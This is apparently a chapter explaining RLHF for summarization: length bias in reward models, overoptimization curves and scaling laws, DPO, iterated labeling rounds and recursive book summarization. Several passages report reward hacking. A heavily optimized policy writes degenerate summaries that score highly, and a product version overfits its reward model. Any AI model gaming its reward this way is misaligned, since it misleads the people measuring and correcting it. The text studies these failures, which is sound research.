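Length is hard to separate from quality when better answers are usually longer. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of model outputs, always picking the longer output would have found the better one 99.3% of the time, while the human judges found it only 66.9% of the time. A regression can barely separate the effects of length and quality in such data, so the researchers generated new outputs that reversed which one was longer and asked annotators to judge the pairs again. They note that rewriting an output to a set length may also change its quality.

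In a simpler test, OpenAI had labelers make small edits to improve summaries from the references or a supervised baseline. Other labelers then compared each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. The table shows how often labelers preferred the edited version and how often reward models scored it higher.

| Effect of the edit on length | Labelers | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
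|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

The averages imply that about a quarter of the edits made the summary shorter. Labelers favored those edits 12 percentage points less often than the ones that added length. Some of that difference may come from a bias toward length, but the shortening edits may also have been smaller improvements.

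The larger reward model favored improved summaries about as often as labelers did when the edit made them longer, but 10 percentage points less often than labelers when the edit made them shorter. Randomness in labelers' choices cannot explain this gap, because a reward model that had learned their typical preference should have favored the improvements at least as often as an individual labeler. The larger model was only slightly better than the smaller one on edits that shortened summaries.

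The main text of the paper gives different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6% for the larger reward model and 76.4% for labelers, a gap of 14 points. Both sets of figures show the same bias, but Stiennon and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Several other results also differ slightly between the main text and the appendix, so the two may use different versions of the models or test data.

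The reward model was still sensitive to small changes in meaning. When an edit corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her" in a summary about a crush, the score rose by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 65% that a person would prefer the corrected version.

### Artificial summaries

OpenAI also built pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better. The table shows how often each reward model scored that summary higher.

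| Better summary | Worse summary | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences | Same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Reference from a storytelling forum | Same reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
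| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference | First two sentences | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Reference | First three sentences | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Reference | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The most impressive result is that both reward models almost always distinguished a summary from a version with the roles reversed. For example, a summary in which a girlfriend lied to her boyfriend has nearly the same words as one in which he lied to her, so a score that counts shared words would hardly distinguish them.

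The smaller reward model scored summaries of r/tifu posts higher about two thirds of the time when an irrelevant question was added, although people use r/tifu to share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice there. Most of the posts in OpenAI's dataset were about relationships, and many asked for advice, so a good summary often ended by asking what to do. The reward model could therefore have learned to favor questions in all summaries even if labelers had judged every advice post correctly.

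The larger reward model preferred a summary with an added question only about a quarter of the time, but it was much worse than the smaller model at rejecting a title written out twice. Real summaries almost never take that form, so the labels probably contained little evidence about it. A preference for length might explain why the larger model favored the doubled title, which is closer to the length of a normal summary. But length can't explain all of that model's mistakes, because the added question also makes a summary longer and the model usually rejected it.

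Labelers did not judge these artificial pairs, so the results depend on the researchers' view of which summary was better. That view is hard to dispute for a repeated title, but less certain for the comparisons with references, because some references were poor.

A flaw does more harm when the policy can exploit it easily. Adding "What should I do?" takes only a few tokens, and a model trained on advice posts already writes such questions often, so the KL penalty would do little to prevent it. A repeated title is much less likely under the supervised baseline, so the penalty would discourage it more strongly.

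### Copying and the news articles

Copying was the main failure in 2019, but it no longer dominated. To measure it, Stiennon and colleagues found the longest sequence of word pairs that the summary and source share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. A summary that reuses many of the post's phrases will score high even if it doesn't copy a whole sentence, so these results aren't comparable with the 2019 rates.

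| Summaries from | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models without training on summaries | 61–76% | 76% |
| Smaller supervised baseline | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Smaller policy | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| Larger supervised baseline | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Larger policy | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| News references | – | 36.8% |

Labelers and researchers still had a mild preference for copied phrases. On pairs from the smaller baseline, labelers chose the summary with more copying 58% of the time, and researchers did so 62% ± 4 of the time. On pairs from the final policy, labelers did so only 53% ± 2 of the time. The preference could be reasonable, because reusing the post's words is a good way to avoid changing its meaning. Training on human feedback slightly increased copying in the smaller model and reduced it in the larger one.

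The researchers checked the 20 of 143 judgments that favored the first three sentences of a news article over the reference summary by 3 points or more, and they agreed with the labelers. The preference had at first looked like the 2019 labelers' habit of favoring copied text. One published example is about a Dutch technology company that hired pole-dancing robots to draw people to an event in London. The reference summary describes the robots' old car parts and camera heads and names the artist who made them, but leaves out the company and the event. It got 3 out of 7 for overall quality, and the first three sentences got 7.

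Labelers favored the reference by a similar margin in only 7 of the 143 cases. Excluding the 20 cases would have raised the references' score by about 0.5 points relative to the copied sentences, so a minority of bad references caused most of the 0.69-point gap.

The researchers read the labelers' explanations during the check, which may have made them more likely to agree with the labelers. They also looked only at the most extreme cases. But anyone can verify that a reference omits the main event or contains facts that aren't in the article. In those cases the references were at fault, and neither the labelers nor the reward model needed correcting.

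### How a mild preference for length grows

OpenAI's token limit restricted how much the length bias could lengthen summaries of Reddit posts. Later projects usually allowed much longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on three preference datasets and measured how much of the increase in reward came from length. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the increase in reward remained, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

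They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. The policy trained on this formula, with the KL penalty keeping its text fluent, beat the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. However, the judges were language models, which may have favored length themselves.

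The human labels were far less biased toward longer answers than the reward model was. On WebGPT, the rule "always choose the longer answer" matched people's choices only 55.7% of the time, while the correlation between the reward model's scores and length was 0.72. The reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most training examples. Their confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, as did most of the confident predictions that were wrong. Length seems to have been much easier to learn than whatever else made people prefer an answer.

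Singhal and colleagues also tried removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the positive correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On a dataset of artificially generated preferences, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

Later studies disagree about how much people prefer longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a very small difference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they choose. Length had the strongest association with people's choices after accounting for the prompt, the model and the position of the response, although the survey had not asked about length. It is hard to write labeling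 instructions that address a preference people do not report.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated people's preferences from models' more directly. They used a language model to rewrite answers, increasing one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and language models acting as judges.

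The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. People therefore slightly disliked the features the reward model favored, which suggests the reward model made errors in learning from its data. Some of the disagreement must also come from randomness in the human votes, since a majority of three people can easily change on a close pair.

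Lists were different because people mostly shared the models' preference for them. The models favored lists 89.5% of the time, and the reward models' mismatch with people was only about 15%. In a sample of those reward models' training data, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Collecting more labels from people with the same taste would not reduce this preference.

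### Correcting one bias can cause another

Length bias remains a practical problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO, doubled an eight-billion-parameter model's average response from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the reward to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's chat benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Corrections to reward models have been less complete. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of several methods left a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length.

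Correcting for length bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a verbose correct answer of about 480. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data, did worse when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

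Fein and colleagues corrected both problems by changing the reward model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction before the model computed its score. On a broader benchmark, the older model's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

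Good results for a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers cannot show how a policy will behave when trained against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. The average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left both roughly unchanged.

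One likely reason is that expressions of uncertainty take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief can drop phrases like "I'm not sure, but". Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing that alone would not have revealed the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. They recommend training a policy against the corrected reward, or at least using the reward for best-of-N selection, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new answers. Batched collection leaves time for this check between rounds, but labelers comparing the new answers would notice that overconfidence had increased only if they checked the facts.

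## When a higher reward began to mean worse summaries

A biased reward model can still improve a policy if training stops early enough. To find out how early, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare their summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimization made the summaries better. With more optimization, they fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually they got worse while their predicted quality kept rising, a problem researchers call overoptimization.

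### How far the policies moved from the labeled summaries

If a summary scores 2 points above the reference, labelers should choose it about 88% of the time. If they choose it only half the time, the score overstates its quality. The error was worse at the far end of OpenAI's curve, where policies with higher predicted preferences had lower real ones. The paper describes the reward model as "anti-correlated with human preferences" at that point. This applies to comparisons between heavily optimized policies, and it doesn't mean the reward model would usually pick the worse of two ordinary summaries.

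The experiment used the third reward model, whose data included only one policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy was 1.8 nats from its baseline. The curve extends to about 250 nats. The three later policies trained against this reward model are probably points near the start of the curve. The table compares them with the policy at the far end of the curve and with the two final policies.

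| Reward model | Penalty strength β | Distance from baseline (nats) | Average penalty | Average increase in each token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 1.1 times |
| Third | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 | 1.2 times |
| Third | 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 times |
| Third | Not stated | About 250 | – | About 180 times |
| Fourth (smaller final policy) | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.90 | 1.5 times |
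| Fourth (larger final policy) | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.70 | 1.3 times |

The last column gives the average distance per token for a 48-token summary. At 250 nats, the policy writes text that the baseline would almost never produce. With β at 0.05, the penalty at that distance would subtract 12.5 points from the reward, so OpenAI must have used a much weaker penalty or none.

The paper plots the curve but does not state where it peaks. We also can't use the curve to judge how close the final policies came to their own peaks, because OpenAI trained them against newer reward models that had learned from more labels. Those labels covered the three milder policies in the table, but none of the training comparisons included a summary from the 250-nat policy, so the final reward models were not trained on the failure OpenAI had found.

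### What the heavily optimized policy wrote

The paper includes eight summaries from the 250-nat policy. For a post about a broken fridge, the reference summary says that the landlord hasn't repaired it in a month despite numerous discussions, and that the poster just wants a cold beer. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It continues with a complaint that this is "negatively effecting" the lease, and ends with an obscene demand for better behavior and "pls halp".

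All eight summaries contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, the word "dumbass" and some version of "thoghtwise". Six mention an attempted compromise, though probably not all six posts described one. Stiennon and colleagues call the samples long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still reflect the gist of the posts.

The repeated phrases look like exaggerated versions of what belongs in a good summary of a relationship post, such as who is at fault, what the poster has tried, what harm the problem is doing and what help they want. Labelers had probably preferred summaries that included these things, and the reward model had learned to score them highly. The policy then found wording that scored even higher and used it everywhere, even for a post by someone who wanted to take up gymnastics. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report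 which phrases raised the score, but it fits the smaller final reward model's tendency to score summaries higher when they ended with an irrelevant "What should I do?"

Labelers would have rejected "thoghtwise" immediately if it had appeared in their comparisons. But the baseline didn't produce summaries like that, so labeling its summaries more carefully could not have prevented this failure.

### Best-of-N raised the score with less movement

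Best-of-N sampling also optimizes against the reward model, but it always selects a summary generated by the baseline. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which summary is selected, whereas in PPO it would make the KL penalty half as strong relative to the reward.

To derive OpenAI's formula for the distance from the baseline, rank all the summaries that the baseline could write for a post by their scores, and let u be the probability that a random sample scores lower than a given summary. For a single sample, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N samples, the density at u is Nu^(N−1), because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

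$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 5.2 nats for N = 512. Reaching 18 nats, the distance of OpenAI's smaller final policy, would take about 180 million samples per post.

The calculation assumes that samples never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different method. If a baseline wrote the same summary every time, choosing among 512 copies would change nothing and the true distance would be zero. OpenAI's baseline sampled with some randomness and wrote dozens of tokens, so exact repeats were probably rare and the formula should be close to the true distance.

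Stiennon and colleagues report, without showing the data, that labelers judged best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average reward to be similar in quality. The PPO policies had moved further from the baseline, but some of that extra movement, such as switching from one synonym to another, apparently made little difference to the score or the quality. A PPO policy 19 nats from the baseline has therefore not necessarily exploited the reward model's mistakes more than a best-of-N policy 5 nats away.

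OpenAI also used best-of-N, with N up to 2,048, to compare reward models with ROUGE, an older score based on shared words. Labelers' preference for the chosen summaries peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models, and at a much lower level. Overoptimization can therefore also happen with a score that isn't learned from human comparisons.

Best-of-N has to generate N samples for each summary it produces. PPO needs a lot of compute to train, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, but the trained policy writes each summary only once.

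### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring the curve precisely would take many human labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of people. The researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure whether the answers had improved.

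For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

R is the improvement over the initial policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps and β how quickly that help runs out. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

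$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The improvement falls to zero when log d = α/β. At that point, the KL divergence from the initial policy is always e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence (d²) of about 20 nats. These constants are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI's summaries.

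| Distance from initial policy (nats) | d | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.43 |
| 9.4 | 3.1 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

The top of the curve is quite flat. In this example, a policy that stops at 9.4 nats gets 94% of the largest possible improvement. Researchers who don't know where the peak is can therefore stop early to avoid passing it, and lose little of the improvement.

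The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With α still at 1, lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, and raising β to 0.5 moves it to 7. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so policies could train further against them before quality declined. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak, although the larger policy had less to gain because it started out better.

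Best-of-N followed a different formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), with its own constants. The researchers chose it using results for N up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Best-of-N both improved and declined over shorter distances than reinforcement learning, but the two methods looked more alike at the same reward-model score. This agrees with what OpenAI's labelers had found in 2020.

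#### Why quality lags behind the score and then falls

Gao and colleagues discuss their results in terms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One form of it involves only random error. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality. A policy that favors high scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both quality and noise are normally distributed, each extra point of score adds an average of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, points of real quality.

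Random error of this kind can explain why OpenAI's summaries improved less than predicted, but not why they eventually got worse, since 0.8 of a point is still an improvement. The decline must have another cause, such as distribution shift, which Gao and colleagues expect caused most of the decline in their own experiments.

#### What the KL penalty did

The researchers also tried several strengths of the KL penalty. At a given distance, a stronger penalty raised the policy's reward-model score but did not measurably improve its gold score. Its effect on real quality was the same as that of stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and PPO already limits how much the policy can change in each update.

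If the same holds for summaries, OpenAI's penalty helped mainly by keeping its policies from moving too far from the supervised model. At 18 nats, a policy trained with the penalty would have written no better summaries than one that reached the same distance without it.

No person judged any of these answers. The gold model and the smaller reward models all came from the GPT-3 family and may have shared mistakes that real labelers would have noticed. The setup also leaves out errors in human labels, such as a labeler choosing an answer that only looks right. The formula describes how a policy exploits the gap between two models, and it may not hold for the gap between a reward model and human judgment.

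### Learning from preferences without reinforcement learning

OpenAI's method combines two separable ideas. The first is to collect people's comparisons and train a model to predict them. The second is to use reinforcement learning to raise a score for a whole text, which works the same way whether the score comes from human preferences, ROUGE or a sentiment classifier. Best-of-N uses only the first idea, so the full method's good results do not show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

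OpenAI's method seems like an indirect way to correct some mistakes. For example, one summary of the post about fleas wrongly included Comfortis among the products that were losing their effect. A labeler could mark those words, and training could make them less likely in that context. Instead, the labeler only chooses between whole summaries. The reward model has to infer the reason for the choice from many examples, and reinforcement learning then has to change the right words.

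But marking wrong words would not help when a summary leaves something out, for example, that the poster is going on a first date. The marks would also cover only posts that people had labeled, so the policy or another model would still have to learn how to apply them to new posts. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that future labelers could edit summaries or explain their choices, but did not train on such feedback.

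#### Direct training has a peak too

A later group of methods trains the policy on comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each text's baseline probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, where β is again the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

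The last term is the same for two summaries of the same post, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the difference into the usual loss for a reward model and adjusts the policy's probabilities to lower that loss. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or new samples.

Direct alignment methods such as DPO also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR task. They tried DPO and two related methods, each with seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. As the policies moved away from their starting models, win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, policies often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got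 worse. The smallest models declined soonest. IPO, one of the three methods, showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so the results are better evidence for a rise and fall than for any exact formula. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

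Direct training without a separate reward model can go wrong because the labels may not rule out a bad summary. Suppose a post has three possible summaries, A, B and C. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. DPO's loss then depends only on the policy's probability of A relative to B. If the baseline gave the two equal probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, but so does one that writes C almost every time and splits the small remainder evenly between A and B, even if C is terrible.

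Real datasets leave far more summaries uncompared than this. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences not in the data. Removing the separate reward model made training simpler, but people still hadn't judged most of what the policy could write.

### Whether more rounds repair the failure

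A new round of labels can show the next reward model what the last policy got wrong. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this might help. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d, each starting where the last one ended and covering d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total improvement is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

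The rounds therefore add βd log k. With the illustrative constants, splitting a total distance of 4.5 into four rounds would raise the improvement from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The formula also doesn't describe what OpenAI did in 2020, because each policy started from a supervised baseline rather than from the previous policy.

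#### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled its answers. They then trained a reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They set the KL penalty at only 0.0001, which let the policies move hundreds of nats. They ran almost every version with eight random seeds.

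After one round, the gold score collapsed to negative values beyond a distance of about 200 nats. The fourth-round policies all kept positive scores at those distances, whichever of the tested methods for reusing labels was used. Training on all the labels collected so far gave the best results, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the newest labels did worse, as did training on a sample drawn from every round and limited to the original dataset size.

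Pooling and the fixed-size sample both used labels from every round, but by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more labels rather than older ones. Each round also had only 1,000 comparisons. Gao's reward models learned almost nothing from datasets of that size, whereas OpenAI's third reward model had about 47,000 comparisons. Pooling may help less when each round is already large.

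Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. A new reward model may score bad answers low, but the policy's output has already lost much of its variety, so there are few good answers for training to reward. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy worked better, but it did not restore the most damaged runs.

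OpenAI made both of the safer choices in 2020: it pooled its labels and restarted its policies. Even with those choices, the simulated policies overoptimized a little after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third. In every round, the distribution of reward-model scores moved away from the gold model's again at large distances. Repeated rounds made the reward model reliable over a wider range of answers, but not over all text.

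#### When a new round reinforces the error

Retraining might even make things worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze a loop in which each reward model learns from the current policy's answers. A policy that exploits a mistake also changes the data for the next reward model. Ordinary PPO ignores this effect, because it treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy which took it into account would maximize

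$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x, y) \rangle$$

I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if answer y became slightly more common in its training data. ḡ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The added term is negative when producing an answer would lead the next reward model to give the policy lower scores. If an answer's score is too high and honest labels would correct it, training on this objective discourages the policy from producing that answer now.

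The researchers turned this into an extra penalty during policy training. It prevented the feedback loop in small simulations, and with a one-billion-parameter language model it produced better answers than ordinary repeated training. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit for any set of answers. In their tests with small neural networks, the loop was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Foresight also carries a risk, because the added term rewards answers that lead the next reward model to overrate the policy. The benefit therefore depends on labels that correct mistakes.

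Even careful labelers cannot correct a mistake that all of a policy's summaries share, such as ending with "pls halp", if they compare those summaries only with one another. Comparing them with reference or baseline summaries would reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to mix sources, as OpenAI did.

#### Repeated rounds with real users

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real people. It describes 15 versions of a chat model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta collected new conversations, had annotators compare replies, trained new reward models and optimized the chat model against them. After the public launch, Meta tested each new version against the current one for a week by randomly assigning users to one or the other.

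Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, but version 12 did not. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user conversations, compared with 50–65% for the successful versions. But active users engaged 2.9% less, and the share of users who engaged on a typical day barely changed. On conversations from internal testing, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the kind of user conversations used to train the reward model.

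Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%. The next three versions increased engagement again. This limit is easy to apply because it doesn't require estimating the KL divergence. But it is based on one failed version, and the right number could be different for another reward model or task.

Engagement is also a poor measure of quality, since people may spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them or wastes their time. The test could show that version 12 had failed at Meta's goal, but not whether the successful versions were better for their users. Although Meta trained new reward models on fresh data throughout the project, optimizing too hard against one of them still made the product worse by the company's own measure.

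## What the book summarization project kept and changed

The 2020 labelers could read a whole Reddit post before judging its summaries. OpenAI then tried the method on novels, which each take more than 12 hours to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut each book into short passages and had a model summarize the passages, then summarize those summaries, until one summary was left. During training, labelers never had to read more than a few pages at a time.

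OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) explains that as models take on harder work, people will find it harder to judge the results. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model's summaries of short passages could help people judge summaries of longer ones.

Reading and summarizing a book took a labeler over 50 times as long as one of the short tasks. The project used about 100,000 comparisons and human-written summaries. In the time those took, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

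### Splitting a book into short tasks

Suppose a novel is 120,000 tokens long. A program cuts it into 200 passages of about 600 tokens, and the policy summarizes each one. These are called leaf tasks, and only in them does the policy read the book's original text. The program then joins consecutive summaries, and the policy summarizes the combined text. Wu and colleagues call this a composition task. A task's height is the number of layers of summaries below it, so a leaf task has height 0.

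The table shows an example of such a tree. The length limits come from the paper, and the number of tasks at each height is one possibility that fits those limits.

| Height | Tasks | Input to each task | Limit on each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 20 | 10 leaf summaries, up to 1,280 tokens | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, up to 1,344 tokens | 384 tokens |
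| 3 | 1 | 3 summaries, up to 1,152 tokens | 384 tokens |

Summarizing the whole book takes 224 tasks, and the final summary is at most about one three-hundredth of the book's length. One policy does every task. The researchers first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1, but a single model worked better.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the policy also gets its own summaries of the text just before it. The GPT-3 models could handle only 2,048 tokens at once. On a leaf task, the passage and its summary use up to 728 tokens, leaving room for about ten full-length earlier summaries, which cover only 5% of the book. If a character from the first chapter returns in the thirtieth, the policy's input may not include who that character is.

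### What carried over from 2020

Wu and colleagues used many of the same labelers, paid them by the hour, trained them at length and talked with them often over Slack. They also kept most of the 2020 quality control. In a new step, a second labeler often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could reply.

Training was again done in rounds, with each reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. A KL penalty kept the policy near a supervised model, usually with a strength of 0.02, compared with 0.05 in the main 2020 runs. The book policies trained for at most 200,000 episodes instead of a million, so the weaker penalty doesn't necessarily mean they moved further from their starting point. The paper doesn't give the final distances.

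Trained labelers wrote summaries, which the paper calls demonstrations, for the supervised model to learn from. These were better training material than Reddit users' own summaries.

The tree added a new kind of distribution shift. In 2020, a new policy wrote different summaries but still read the same Reddit posts. In a composition task, the policy reads summaries that a model wrote, so changing the policy also changes the text it has to summarize in later tasks. The effect is greatest near the top of the tree and late in the book.

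Wu and colleagues therefore began with the easiest part of each book. Labelers first worked only on the leaves under the first height-1 task. Once those summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the height-1 task itself, completing what they called the first subtree, and later moved on to the full tree. They made each move when they judged the models good enough. They did not measure the shift systematically, but further training on leaves generally improved the ratings at height 1, where the policy had better leaf summaries to work from.

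### Judging each summary for its length

Stiennon and colleagues had corrected for the length bias only in their evaluation. Wu and colleagues tried to keep it out of the labels by changing the question they asked labelers. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labelers were to imagine that the writers had budgets of 100 and 200 tokens, and to choose the summary that used its budget better.

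The researchers report that length then had an insignificant effect on quality, so they did not adjust their results for it. They give no figures and do not say whether the reward model, like some of the 2020 reward models, favored longer summaries more than labelers did.

Other changes may have helped. The guidelines penalized summaries for including minor details as well as for leaving out important ones, which gave labelers a reason to reject padding. Labelers also wrote demonstrations to suggested lengths, mostly between half the limit and the full limit, so the supervised model learned to write summaries of different lengths. The project did not test the budget rule separately from these changes.

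The rule also has a drawback. A good 100-token summary and a 200-token one that is equally good for its length should get the same rating, even if nearly every reader would find the longer one more useful. A policy therefore can't learn from the labels how long a summary should be. Someone has to decide that separately, as OpenAI did by setting length limits for each height.

### When comparisons were worth more than demonstrations

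The 2020 project could not show whether good demonstrations would have worked as well as comparisons. The book project could test this because the same trained labelers produced both kinds of data.

A labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Reading took up much of the time needed for a comparison, so labelers usually compared all three pairs among three summaries of the same passage. This should have cut the time per comparison to about 2.3 minutes, and in practice it took 1.8.

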